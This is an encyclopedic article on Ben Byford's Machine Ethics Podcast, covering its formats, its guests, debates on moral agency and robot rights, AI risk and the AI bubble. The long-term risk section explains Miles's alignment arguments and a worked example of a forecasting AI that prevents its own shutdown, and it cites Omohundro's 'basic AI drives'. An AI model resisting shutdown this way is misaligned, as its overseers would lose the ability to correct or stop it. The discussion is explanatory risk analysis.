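# Ben Byford and The Machine Ethics Podcast

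## Who Ben Byford is and how the podcast works

Ben Byford is a games designer, web developer, teacher and AI ethics consultant who works in Bristol, England. Since March 2016 he has hosted *The Machine Ethics Podcast*, a series of interviews about AI and its effects on society. Guests have included philosophers, roboticists, lawyers, designers, novelists and people who advise companies. The 119th episode, with Carol Roderick on AI jargon, came out on 1 December 2026. On the podcast's home page, Byford sounds slightly surprised that the show has lasted over ten years.

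Byford started out in web design, working mainly as a freelance designer from 2009 to 2018, according to SOUR's *Machine Learning Ethics* (2025), the notes to an interview he gave on another podcast. His jobs ranged from large projects for Virgin.com to small-business sites, and he often acted as a go-between for developers and clients, putting both sides' jargon into plain language. He also co-founded Eulergy, a matchmaking service for researchers, and ran Co-op Mode, a shared workspace for game developers.

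Games now take up much of his working life. His company, Nuclear Candy Games, makes its own games and builds, prototypes and ports games for clients. Its entry in a local trade directory, Bristol Creative Industries' *Nuclear Candy Games*, also describes him as a lecturer in data science, design and coding. He became a director of Bristol Games Hub, which supports the city's game makers, on 26 April 2024, according to Companies House's record for *BRISTOL GAMES HUB LTD*. Develop's *Ben Byford*, a speaker page for a games conference, advertises his talk on the ethics of using AI in games. Byford also has a consultancy, Ethical by Design, which he announced in July 2018 in the notes to episode 21, for companies that want to put responsible AI into practice.

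### Why the show began, and what its name covers

In *Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast*, a three-minute introduction to the show, Byford (2021) traced it to an interest in AI, big data and automation that began in 2015. He wanted to learn from people who knew more than he did and to pass on what they told him. His standard biography also gives 2015 as the podcast's starting year, but the first episode is dated 8 March 2016. In that episode, *Testing automated cars Nick Reed*, Byford and Reed (2016) discussed how the UK was testing driverless vehicles. Reed worked at the transport research body TRL and was technical lead of GATEway, a government project on automated vehicles in Greenwich.

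The Machine Ethics Podcast now covers more than machine ethics. Its About page describes a move from AI towards the ethics of technology in general, with conversations that also cover current affairs, the future of work and the environment. Strictly, *machine ethics* means the attempt to build moral reasoning or moral limits into machines, and the study of whether anyone can or should do this. *AI ethics* is the much wider study of how people should build and use AI, and of its harms and benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives machine ethics only part of one heading, shared with moral status and responsibility. *Responsible AI* means the practices and rules by which an organisation tries to build and use AI without causing harm.

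*AI safety* is harder to define. Robert Miles, who explains the field on YouTube, warned Byford that people use its terms in different ways. In *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), he defined AI safety broadly as the ways AI systems might cause problems or be dangerous, and what people can do about it. He compared it with nuclear safety, which covers laboratory workers' exposure to radiation, reactor meltdowns, waste disposal and the spread of weapons. He sorted AI's dangers into near-term and long-term, and into accidents and misuse. A self-driving car crash is a near-term accident, and a company's abuse of personal data is near-term misuse. His own concern is long-term accidents, above all alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Under his definition, invasions of privacy and unfair treatment by race or gender count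 as safety problems, so much of AI ethics falls within AI safety.

A driverless car shows how the four terms differ. AI ethics covers whether such cars should share the road with pedestrians, and who gains and who gets hurt if they do. Machine ethics is about whether the car's software could itself weigh one person's safety against another's. AI safety involves keeping the car from crashing and keeping hijackers out of its controls. Responsible AI includes the manufacturer's testing rules and sign-off procedures. Byford's conversations mix all four. His notes to a June 2026 interview with the researcher Rebecca Raper, for example, list the safety of large language models (LLMs, systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language), AI governance, "moral assurance" and the sidelining of AI ethics.

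### Formats

Most episodes of the Machine Ethics Podcast are plain interviews. Of 119 episodes, counting those on the episode list and the four newest on the home page, 96 are conversations with one or two guests. Recent interviews mostly last between 45 minutes and an hour.

Of the other 23, six are reviews of the year, beginning with 2020, in which Byford and a guest discuss the news. Another six come from events: the CogX show in London in 2017, an AI retreat in Norway, the digital-rights conference ORGcon, a Data Science Festival panel, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of a Bristol conference on AI ethics, risks and safety. In two "DeepDives", several specialists discuss a single subject. The first, in December 2021, covered games, and its three guests included Richard Bartle, co-author of the 1978 virtual world MUD. The second, on AI and the environment, was the hundredth episode. Eight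 more are compilations of clips from earlier interviews, and the remaining one is the short introduction.

Byford tells newcomers to begin with episode 18, *AI 101 with Greg Edwards* (Byford and Edwards, 2018), which is a good introduction to how he works. Greg Edwards, a data scientist, explains neural networks using the example of house prices. The program receives facts about a house, such as its floor area and number of windows, and guesses the price, at first almost at random. It then compares the guess with the real price and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After thousands of houses the predictions are accurate, but a person can't make sense of the internal numbers, which is why Edwards calls the network a black box. He adds that this matters more when the network predicts where to send police patrols. Byford, a web designer, repeats the explanation in simpler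 words to make sure it is clear, then adds that sending many officers to one place changes that place.

The transcripts give readers an uneven picture of the show. Fifty of the first 115 episodes have transcripts, including only one of the first 34. Every episode from 2023 has one, but no episode from 2022 does. For several of the best-known academic guests from 2017 and 2018, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the only text is therefore a few lines of notes. Speech-recognition software produced at least some of the transcripts, and it makes mistakes with names, such as "Mark Cockerber" for the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh.

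### The same three questions

Byford opened his interview with Edwards by asking "What is AI?", a question he said he asks everyone. He also regularly asks guests what excites them about AI and what scares them. He has edited the answers into seven short compilations, three on the first question and two on each of the others.

Edwards answered that AI is the goal of making a machine that shows some form of intelligence, not any one technology, so anyone who cannot define intelligence cannot define AI either. He cited John McCarthy, who coined the term in the 1950s, as saying that once a thing works, nobody calls it AI any more. Three years later, Miles based his answer on the same observation. He told Byford that AI is a moving target, like the word "technology", which people seldom use for bicycles or scissors. Working out an airline's flight schedule by computer once counted as AI but is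 now ordinary software. Miles thought the same job would count as AI again if done with a neural network, because the method would be new and unreliable. Nobody calls a combine harvester a robot, because it is neither.

These two answers agree on how the word is used but differ on what it refers to. For Edwards, the aim stays fixed, however badly people define it. For Miles, the word mostly reflects which tasks people still think of as belonging to human minds. The AI ethics adviser Reid Blackman gave a third answer, which Machine Ethics Podcast's *Special edition* condenses to software that learns by example. This definition is the easiest of the three to apply, but it leaves a lot out. In Edwards's history of the field, McCarthy tried to write out expert chess knowledge as rules, while Arthur Samuel had a computer play draughts against itself and learn from the results. Blackman's definition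 includes Samuel's program but not McCarthy's. A law or company policy on "AI" that used this definition would not cover a benefits system built on hand-written rules, however badly it treated people.

Other guests were less willing to accept the question. Guy Gadney, who works on interactive storytelling, found the term "AI" too broad, and the data scientist Marie Oldfield argued that AI does not truly exist.

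Asking every guest the same questions lets a listener compare a barrister's answer with a roboticist's, or answers from 2018 with answers from 2024, without allowing for differences in wording. A listener can also compare one person's answers across questions. Oldfield, for example, doubted that AI exists and was not scared of it. Going by the guest lists in AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2024) and AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2025), and in the July 2024 compilation on fears, three people appear in the latest volumes on all three questions: Coeckelbergh, the curator Sarah Brin and the futurist Roger Spitz.

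Byford picks the guests and clips for the compilations, so they shouldn't be treated as a survey. The question has also changed, from "our AI mediated future" in the 2021 volumes to simply AI in the later ones. The short summaries can mislead too. According to the summary of the 2024 volume on fears, the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates discusses a lack of emotional intelligence in AI. In the recording, *What scares you about AI?* (Byford, 2024), he fears very good technical people who lack emotional intelligence, and his example is a senior Google researcher who saw steps towards consciousness in language models. Interviews with repeat guests are better evidence of how views change over time than the compilations are. The ethicist Olivia Gambelin, for example, appeared in 2020, 2023 and 2024, and all three conversations have transcripts.

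### How the subjects changed

The Machine Ethics Podcast's yearly output has ranged from seven episodes in 2022 to fifteen in 2021, with thirteen so far in 2026. Byford sorts episodes by subject in the podcast's *Playlists*, which go up to episode 106 (December 2025).

| Playlist | Episodes | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 30 | March 2017 | October 2025 |
| Business | 18 | January 2018 | November 2025 |
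| Legislation | 13 | July 2016 | December 2024 |
| Robots | 8 | March 2017 | October 2020 |
| Creativity | 8 | April 2020 | May 2024 |
| Design | 7 | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| Machine ethics | 7 | July 2017 | October 2025 |
| Existential risk | 6 | March 2016 | January 2024 |
| Generative AI | 6 | September 2023 | July 2025 |
| Automated vehicles | 5 | March 2016 | August 2018 |

These counts are rough because one episode can be on several playlists, and some episodes are missing from playlists where they clearly belong. The interview with Miles, for example, is listed under artificial general intelligence (AI that can competently do most of the tasks people can) but not under existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The dates are more informative than the totals. Driverless cars were the subject of three of the eight episodes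 in 2016 but had disappeared from the playlists by autumn 2018. Robots continued to appear for two more years. In 2017, half the episodes were with academics who worked on robots or machine ethics, including Susan and Michael Anderson, early figures in machine ethics.

From 2019 to 2022, many guests were people who write rules or help companies follow them. Jacob Turner talked about law, John C. Havens about technical standards, Josie Young about responsible AI at Microsoft, and Ryan Carrier about audits. The podcast then turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code, and invited people whose livelihoods it affects. Between June 2023 and May 2024, five of eleven episodes were about design, art, creative work or storytelling.

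The show notes also help date these shifts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, appears in May 2019, GPT-3 in December 2020 and ChatGPT in February 2023, but the abbreviation "LLM" does not appear until February 2024. A form of the word "anthropomorphise", meaning to attribute human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that may lack them, appears in the notes to only one episode before 2026, compared with five of the thirteen episodes since the start of that year. By then Byford was also talking to guests about an AI investment bubble, companion chatbots and the effect of AI on education, and the notes are noticeably more sceptical than they were when driverless cars were a prominent topic.

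### Money and audience

Byford asks listeners for donations through Patreon, where supporters pay creators directly, as he did in 2018. He has also invited companies to sponsor episodes. The home page credits the show to both Byford and Ethical by Design, and the 2021 introduction advertises the consultancy's services. This interest is relevant when an episode discusses why companies should hire an outside consultant, as one on responsible AI strategy did in December 2024.

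The show reaches some of its audience through AIhub, a site run by the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence. AIhub posted the second "What is AI?" compilation in June 2021 (*The Machine Ethics Podcast*, 2021) and was still republishing episodes in August 2026, when it featured the Raper interview (*The Machine Ethics podcast*, 2026).

Figures for direct listening are incomplete. Each episode page shows plays and downloads on the show's own website, but not listening on Spotify, Apple's podcast app or YouTube. The highest counts belong to three driverless-car episodes from 2016: 2,919 for Byford and McCormick (2016), in *Law and autonomous cars with Lucy McCormick*, 2,490 for Byford and Channon (2016), in *Insurance and automated cars with Matthew Channon*, and 2,164 for the first episode. The Miles interview has 662, and Byford and Moretti (2024), in *Socio-technical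 systems with Lisa Talia Moretti*, has 411. Older pages have had longer to collect plays, but age does not fully explain the differences, because the 2024 compilation on fears has 765 and its 2021 predecessor, *What scares you about AI?*, has 494. The only figures from a listening app come from Castbox, where Byford's *Machine Ethics Podcast episodes* had 335 subscribers and 1,942 plays in March 2026, or about 18 plays for each of the 109 episodes then out. Castbox is a minor app, so the true audience must be larger, but there is no sign of a mass audience in these figures.

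## Whether machines can be moral, and whether they can be wronged

Whether a machine can be moral is a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it, though the two are easy to confuse. Philosophers distinguish *moral agents*, which can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do, from *moral patients*, which matter morally for their own sake. An adult human is both, a dog is a patient but on most views not an agent, and a hammer is neither. The host and guests of the Machine Ethics Podcast often discuss the two questions together. In *47. Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (Byford and Gunkel, 2020), Byford asked why anyone should consider robots "moral patients and agents at all".

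### Two methods for programming moral choices

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine that can make moral decisions, though authors disagree about what that requires. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* teaching slides call a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers made it to avoid unethical outcomes, and an explicit one if it encodes or learns ethics and chooses its actions on that basis. A lift that won't move with its doors open is an implicit agent at most. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, whom Byford interviewed in October 2017, want machines to be explicit agents. According to *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), they began the machine ethics research programme at the turn of the century.

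The Andersons work with prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. A nurse ought to respect a patient's wishes and prevent harm, but sometimes can't do both. A list of duties doesn't settle which one should take priority. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons explain how a computer can learn this from cases. They adapted the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the result on further cases, and repeats until principle and intuition agree.

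In an invented example, a patient refuses a tablet from a care robot. The robot can accept the refusal or call a nurse, and the programmers score how far each option satisfies or violates each duty. Ethicists then judge some clear cases. They say the robot should accept the refusal of a vitamin pill, but should call the nurse if a confused patient refuses a vital heart drug. A learning program looks for a principle that fits both verdicts, such as calling the nurse whenever serious harm is likely. In the next case, a patient fully understands the danger and still refuses the heart drug, and the ethicists say the robot should accept this. The principle gives the wrong answer, so the program has to revise it to allow for the patient's understanding, and test it again.

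The Andersons got a robot to follow an ethical principle and presented it in *Scientific American* in October 2010, according to Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlist*. The obvious weakness of their method is that it relies on experts with clear intuitions. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, pointed out that making ethical decisions every day doesn't make everyone an expert in ethics. That is a fair reason to consult ethicists, but it doesn't help with the dilemmas that divide them, where guidance would be most useful.

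In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (2015), Lucas and Comstock proposed a simpler scheme for machines that care for patients. They argued that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means choosing an option that should do enough good, though not necessarily the most. Instead of ranking duties, programmers would have to decide how to measure welfare and how much is enough, which doesn't seem much easier.

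Derek Leben starts from a theory rather than from cases. The notes to *23. How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben* (Byford and Leben, 2018) trace his approach to another of Rawls's ideas, the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who in it they will be. Rawls argued that they would guard against ending up worst off. The corresponding rule for a machine is maximin, which selects the action whose worst-off person fares best. A driverless car would estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then pick the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest.

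The figures below are an illustration, not Leben's own.

| Action | First person's chance | Second person's chance | Lowest chance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Under maximin, the car picks the option with the higher minimum chance of survival. That minimum is 0.4 if it stays in its lane and 0.3 if it swerves, so it stays. But staying raises the second person's chance by only 0.1 and lowers the first person's by 0.4, so the car should swerve if the aim is to maximize the expected number of survivors, which is the sum of the two chances.

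Whether this trade-off is fair depends on how people in the original position would reason. The economist John Harsanyi, a critic of Rawls, thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone. They would then compare the averages, 0.6 and 0.45, and choose to swerve. Rawls replied that they have no basis for assuming equal odds. Larger groups make maximin harder to defend. If swerving gave nine people a 0.9 chance and a tenth person 0.39, while staying gave all ten 0.4, maximin would still keep the car in its lane, even though swerving would save more than four more lives on average. But adding up everyone's chances has the opposite fault, because it allows one person's chance to fall to zero whenever the others gain slightly more in total. The manufacturer has to choose between these approaches before it sells the car.

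### Doubts about moral machines

In the Machine Ethics Podcast episode list, the notes to Byford's July 2022 interview with the AI ethics adviser Reid Blackman include "machine ethics as a fools errand". They don't include Blackman's reasons, so his dismissal deserves little weight here.

Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines* with Colin Allen, is a more informative critic because he helped to start the field. In *90. An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), he recalled when perhaps a hundred people in the world cared about these issues. He joked that 10,000 people now think they are AI ethicists. Yet he said very little work has gone into machines with any moral sensitivity, although a few experimenters are trying to combine rules with learning. He complained that computer scientists prefer to talk about "value alignment", as if using the term dealt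 with the ethics.

Wallach described the aim of *Moral Machines* as fairly modest: he and Allen wanted to know how a machine that looks after someone at home would recognise that it faced a moral problem. This is a serious difficulty for the Andersons and Leben, because their methods begin only after somebody has listed the options and the people at risk. Wallach's advice on hard choices is to examine the drawbacks of every option, including unlikely disasters, and then to prefer the one that leaves the mind quiet. Byford said afterwards that this last part felt "a little bit, fuzzy". It is also unclear what a machine could use in place of a quiet mind.

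Oliver Bridge, who lectures in education at the University of Exeter, thinks that making a machine moral shouldn't start with rules. He argued in *104. Fostering morality with Dr Oliver Bridge* (Byford and Bridge, 2025) that people can know the right thing to do and still not do it, because moral behaviour depends on emotion. A virtue such as compassion is partly a habit of feeling, and someone who has it doesn't need to calculate what to do. Any rule broad enough to cover every situation will also be vague. Bridge would therefore build morality into a machine's architecture from the beginning, whereas most current work tries to restrict what a finished machine does.

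He admits that machines have no emotions as people understand them, so he looks at where moral habits come from. He cited a comparison of 15 primate species that linked unprompted food sharing to caring for other individuals' young, and concluded that a species' morality reflects how its members socialise. More generally, he thinks people call something good when it helps the larger system it belongs to. A social media algorithm belongs to a system that includes its users as well as the company, so one that feeds despairing posts to an anxious teenager is bad, even if it produces a lot of engagement.

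This works well for the algorithm, but what helps a system can wrong one of its members. For example, punishing an innocent person might calm a town. Bridge also has no method for socialising a machine. When Byford asked whether theories of child development could help, Bridge replied that human and machine learning are "cheese and chalk" and that he doesn't consciously apply one to the other.

Jen Semler, a philosopher whose Oxford thesis was *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), sets a higher standard than the Edinburgh slides do. In *108. Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), she defined a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action". Action, unlike mere behaviour, requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. The agent must also identify what matters morally in a situation, weigh the reasons, decide, and have some understanding of its obligations. A car running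 maximin would probably fail this test, because its programmers did the moral thinking. Semler said no existing AI system comes close to passing. The only sure way she knows to produce a moral agent is to raise a child, but researchers could look for evidence of moral agency in a system's internal representations and in how consistently it reasons about moral cases.

Semler does not think a moral agent has to be conscious. Her example is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but feels nothing. It could still notice reasons and act on them, so she counts it as a moral agent. Her argument is weakest on responsibility. Byford wondered how anyone would punish such a system, and Semler answered that this depends on one's theory of responsibility. Shortly before, she had said that even people who choose badly can give reasons and "genuinely apologise".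 An apology from something that can't feel regret hardly seems genuine, so if moral agents must be able to apologise genuinely, they may have to be conscious.

Semler also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on the zombie argument. Companies want AI that works without constant checking, but most decisions involve values, and nobody can neatly separate the values from the technical part. A company can either release the system anyway and accept the harm, or restrict it and make it less useful. She would leave moral decisions to people for now. She thinks even a perfectly unbiased prediction of reoffending would not be enough for a bail hearing, because the defendant is owed a decision by someone who recognises them as a person.

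Rebecca Raper has changed her mind about what to build. When she first appeared, in August 2020, she was writing a doctorate called "Autonomous Moral Artificial Intelligence", and the episode's notes list moral capacity and "morals as constraints". By the time of *112. Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (Byford and Raper, 2026), she was teaching robotics at Cranfield University and thought the task was less about replicating human morality than about "safety assurance". She said that choosing human values for a machine favours whichever values the developers choose. She compared adding guardrails to a finished system to policing it, and said that more powerful systems need more policing. She proposed that people govern how a system makes decisions before and during its training, with film age ratings as a simple model.

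Byford pointed out that training data already gives a model values, even if nobody adds any later, and asked how the governance would work. Raper said this still needed research. Her proposal still requires someone to choose values. A film board has to decide what is suitable for children, and Raper wants assurance that an AI agent's decisions are "in line with ethics", which requires someone to decide whose ethics to use.

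### Whether anyone can wrong a machine

Semler thinks anything conscious is a moral patient, whether or not it is a moral agent. She leaves open whether anything besides consciousness can make a being a moral patient. If nothing else can, her zombie, which is not conscious, could have duties to people who have none to it.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues against treating robots as persons. The notes to *9. Joanna J Bryson* (Byford and Bryson, 2017) list "AI as slaves", which echoes her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. In the essay, she argues that people design robots and decide their goals, and that treating robots as persons diverts care from real people and lets makers and owners escape responsibility for what their machines do. She adds that if people could make a robot they had obligations to, they should choose not to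 make it.

This is sensible advice to manufacturers, but it doesn't cover what to do if one of them ignores it. If a company did build a machine that could suffer, owning the machine would not make its suffering unimportant.

David Gunkel, a media scholar and the author of *Robot Rights*, thinks Bryson's side relies on a humanism that treats everything except people as a resource. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he bases moral standing on relations. On this view, people deal with a thing first and decide afterwards whether it is a "who" or a "what". Gunkel gave the example of his grandfather, who kept dogs for hunting and shot those that wouldn't hunt, as he might throw away a broken tool. Gunkel's own dog, of the same breed, is a member of the family. He said that people's relationship with dogs has changed in that time, though the dogs haven't.

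He also compared robots to rivers. New Zealand has recognised a river as a legal person without anyone having to show that it feels anything. He argued that even "dumb" robots might need rights because of what mistreating them could do to society. But Bryson could accept a law against kicking robots, passed to protect the people who watch, without granting that the robot had any standing.

Byford objected that, on the relational view, two people could have different dealings with the same robot and reach different moral conclusions. Gunkel saw this as an opening for dialogue. His grandfather's dogs make the problem worse. Most people would say that the dogs could suffer and that shooting them was wrong even then. That is difficult to explain if standing comes from the relationship, because his grandfather saw the dogs as tools. On this view, a company could also create standing by designing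 a product that people grow fond of.

Josh Gellers, a political scientist, focuses mainly on law. He explained in *75. The moral status of non-humans with Josh Gellers* (Byford and Gellers, 2023) that he became interested when Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship to a robot called Sophia. He had also heard from Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and wanted to find it a lawyer. Gellers thought Lemoine had misunderstood the law. Corporations are legal persons regardless of whether they can suffer, and Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature.

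Both Gellers and Gunkel deny that they want robots to have the full set of human rights. Gunkel uses the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities, any of which a law could grant separately. Gellers expects protection from cruelty to come first, and cites a survey by Lima and colleagues in which people were most willing to extend this right to AI. His argument is weakened by how flexible legal personhood is. If a state can give it to a company for convenience, having it is no evidence that the holder can be wronged. Giving it to robots could also do harm, because a company usually has assets that a court can seize, but a robot might have none, and its maker could then leave it to take the blame.

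### What Byford says himself

Byford told both Wallach and Semler that he named the podcast before he knew machine ethics was an academic field. He then became absorbed in the field. In March 2023 he told Gellers that he had more of a stake in machine ethics than in the argument over robot rights, and that he didn't like to take sides on the show. He was less reserved with Bridge in September 2025, when he said it was a "bug bear" that work on alignment had taken "all the oxygen in the room", although people had been asking about robot and computer ethics for some 20 years.

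Byford would like people to be able to design moral machines. When Semler said in the February 2026 episode that she knew only how to raise a child, he replied that, as a designer, he found this "very unsatisfying". In May 2026 he told Raper that current AI doesn't necessarily have the "moral, reflective, skin-in-the-game intelligence" that people might want from it. In his closing remarks he said that talk of guardrails and governance didn't seem to deal with the problem "head-on", though he added that this might just be a personal feeling. In August 2018 he called Rawls's original position one of his favourite ethical thought experiments, though this doesn't commit him to the maximin rule.

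Byford mostly asks about consciousness rather than stating a view. In June 2024 he asked Wallach whether artificial moral agents would need to be conscious, and gave no answer of his own. He came closest to a position when he told Semler that it is hard to know whether even people are conscious, or to find a firm test beyond behaviour.

Byford's comments on robot rights are cautious. In October 2020 he asked Gunkel whether the law might simply need more categories than persons and property. After the Gellers interview he said that AI and robots having rights of their own was "still sort of science fiction", but that the conditions for such rights were probably worth discussing anyway.

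Byford has been most direct about anthropomorphism. Gunkel told him in 2020 that it was a feature of social life that people should manage rather than eliminate. In the Semler interview, Byford wanted companies to discourage it by making chatbots sound "bizarre" and obviously robotic, so that users would keep their distance.

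## Long-term AI risk and AI hype

Some guests on the Machine Ethics Podcast think advanced AI could end human civilisation, while others think the companies building it are selling a fantasy. Byford's January 2021 conversation with Robert Miles is the fullest transcript on the first view. Miles sorts the dangers of AI by time span and by whether they involve accident or misuse, and long-term accidents worry him most. By "long term" he largely means artificial general intelligence (AGI). He set long-term misuse aside because he saw little point in getting an AGI into the right hands while nobody knew how to make it do what anyone wanted.

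### Alignment, control and happiness

Miles treats generality as a matter of degree. Stockfish plays only chess, AlphaZero can learn chess, Go or shogi, and MuZero can also learn Atari video games. An AGI would go further in the same direction and be able to act in the physical world. He expects people to want one because some jobs are that broad. A program that ran a company, for example, would have to read all kinds of information, model the world in detail and predict how people behave.

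An older name for this difficulty is the *control problem*, or how to keep an AGI in check. Miles dislikes the term because it suggests that people could restrain a superintelligence whose goals differed from theirs. He doesn't say this is impossible, but he thinks nobody could be confident of it and the stakes are too high to rely on outwitting the machine. He prefers *alignment*, because a system that already shared people's goals would help without having to be contained. But nobody could be certain that alignment had worked either, so his reasoning also supports keeping some controls as a backup.

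Somebody also has to say what the goals are, which Miles calls the specification problem. He uses human happiness as an example. Suppose engineers managed to define happiness exactly and told a very capable system to maximize it. The system might put everyone on a heroin drip, or connect them to a machine that feeds pleasant experiences into the brain. It would have followed its instructions, but hardly anyone would choose to live that way. Miles sees this as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Making people a little happier usually improves their lives, but that stops being true when a system pursues happiness and nothing else.

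Miles said that almost everyone in the field agrees that writing down a goal and pressing "go" won't work. One alternative is value learning, in which a system watches people and infers what they care about. This works best if people act rationally, which they often don't. For example, a system that sees a cyclist try a trick and land on his face has to work out whether he meant to. Another problem is that a system that learns everything in advance then has to act in a world that its own arrival has changed. Miles saw more promise in an approach from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which the machine starts out unsure of its goal and keeps treating people's behaviour as evidence of what that goal is.

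Byford had brought up the book but wasn't satisfied with it. He said people have all sorts of values, some of which hurt others, so a machine that learns from people might serve one person in ways that harm everyone else. Miles agreed. He concentrates on one machine and one person because nobody has solved even that, and because he can't imagine solving the larger problem first. That is a sensible order for research, but it undermines his reason for ignoring long-term misuse. Once somebody solves the one-person case, an AGI will do what its owner wants, so who owns it will matter a great deal.

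### Intelligence and survival

Byford's best challenge was that the argument seemed to assume a machine with a drive of its own, since without one it would sit idle. He suspected people of "conflating intelligence with something like survival". Stockfish, for example, plays superb chess but does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program.

Miles replied that the relevant idea is *agency*. An agent is anything that has a goal and chooses its actions to further it. The simplest case is a thermostat, which turns on the air conditioning if someone warms the room. A chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate. Many real problems have the same form, and if the agent is cleverer than its makers, it will probably achieve its goal, so they need to choose the right goal. Miles added that none of this requires consciousness. He would rather people didn't build conscious machines, partly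 because switching off a faulty one would raise moral questions.

This answers half of Byford's objection. The machine wouldn't be idle, because its makers would have given it something to do. But Miles's definition doesn't explain why it would try to survive. A thermostat, for example, counteracts changes in temperature but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

Byford suggested the task of predicting tomorrow's weather, which seemed to have little to do with people. Miles said a narrow program could do this perfectly well, but giving the job to an AGI would probably be "apocalyptic". More sensors make for better forecasts, so the system would treat any land without sensors as wasted. People are also unpredictable, so a system that aims for accurate forecasts over many years has a reason to make the world more predictable, at their expense. If it only ever aimed to predict the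 next day's weather, he said, "we might be okay".

Some invented figures show why the time span matters. Suppose a system scores a point for each correct daily forecast and gets 90% of them right. If only tomorrow's score counts, its expected score is 0.9 points whether or not someone switches it off the day after. If its makers tell it to maximise its total over 1,000 days, its expected total is 900 points if it stays on and 0.9 if someone switches it off after the first day. If the system knows about the switch and can prevent its use, doing so raises the expected total by 899.1 points, even if nobody designed the system to want to survive.

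Byford was right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to survive. Miles's argument instead depends on a system having a long-term goal and enough access to the world to act on it. Designers have some control over both. People who accept every step of the argument can still disagree about whether companies will build such a system.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made the general version of this argument earlier, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008): systems with many different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers prevented it. The notes to *109. Intelligence explosion with James Barrat* (Byford and Barrat, 2026) also list "AI basic drives" as a topic. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, wrote *Our Final Invention* and *The Intelligence Explosion*. According to the notes, he and Byford were "trying to stay positive" as they discussed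 extinction, regulation and companies that put profit before responsibility. The episode has no transcript, so it is unclear whether Byford accepted the argument about drives.

Byford had been interviewing people about advanced AI since March 2016, the podcast's first month, when his guest was Calum Chace, the author of *Surviving AI*. In March 2020 he interviewed Rohin Shah, who worked with Miles on a newsletter about alignment research. Byford called his conversation with Miles "kind of a continuation" of the Shah interview, which has no transcript.

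### Machines that want nothing

Five years after the Miles interview, the notes to *111. Effects of AI with Dietmar Fischer* (Byford and Fischer, 2026) included "the fact that AI's don't want for anything". Byford made this claim while he and Fischer, an economist turned marketer with his own podcast about AI, were discussing people who form relationships with chatbots. He said that a chatbot has nothing at stake and doesn't want to be anyone's friend. Fischer replied that companies program chatbots to seem as if they do, to keep people talking.

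Byford's claim is compatible with Miles's. A thermostat doesn't want anything in the sense Byford meant, but it still turns on the air conditioning. Byford doesn't believe a machine has to want something before it can do harm. When Fischer asked whether AI might wipe out or control humanity, Byford answered "possibly". He said people are giving AI systems too much access, for example to their email, and could "quite easily let it hurt us" even though the systems don't know what they are doing. Fischer had already described a story in which tiny mining robots destroy the Moon because a fault makes them copy themselves endlessly.

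Byford explained his worry with *Star Trek*. He said people wanted a machine like Spock, the strictly logical officer, and got one like Kirk, the captain who acts on feeling, but they still treat it as Spock. Fischer remembered a role-playing game in which an evil Vulcan tried to kill a noisy teammate because it was the logical thing to do. He said a Spock-like system that set out to kill humanity would be good at it, whereas a Kirk-like system's mistakes would leave people some room. This is close to Miles's position that making a machine more competent without getting its goal right could make things worse.

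Fischer's more immediate fear was unemployment. He thought new kinds of work might eventually appear, but pointed out that Berlin took 20 or 30 years to adapt to industrialisation, with terrible poverty in the meantime. He thought a rise in unemployment of about ten percentage points would help populists. Byford asked about a better outcome, in which AI gives people more time for their families, exercise and creative work. He said people had heard that promise about technology before, and he hoped the result wouldn't just be more toil.

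### Inflated prices and inflated claims

The podcast's sceptics worry more about excessive spending on AI than about AI escaping human control. In *105. The AI Bubble with Tim El-Sheikh* (Byford and El-Sheikh, 2025), El-Sheikh, a biomedical scientist who has founded several technology companies, said that AI cost far too much to run and wasn't producing adequate returns. Firms were borrowing heavily to fill data centres with chips that would last three to five years. Worn-out chips are useless, unlike the railways and fibre-optic cables to which supporters often compare the boom, which remained useful after their builders went bankrupt. This is a good point, because the companies will have to keep replacing chips even if demand holds up.

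El-Sheikh's timing is less convincing. He had expected the bubble to burst by the end of 2024, and he blamed Donald Trump's election for keeping it inflated. His new prediction was a partial crash, a government bailout and a much worse crash after Trump leaves office, which is hard to disprove. He also suspected that the data centres were really meant to store information about people. Storage alone wouldn't require the expensive processors he complained about, although analysing the information might.

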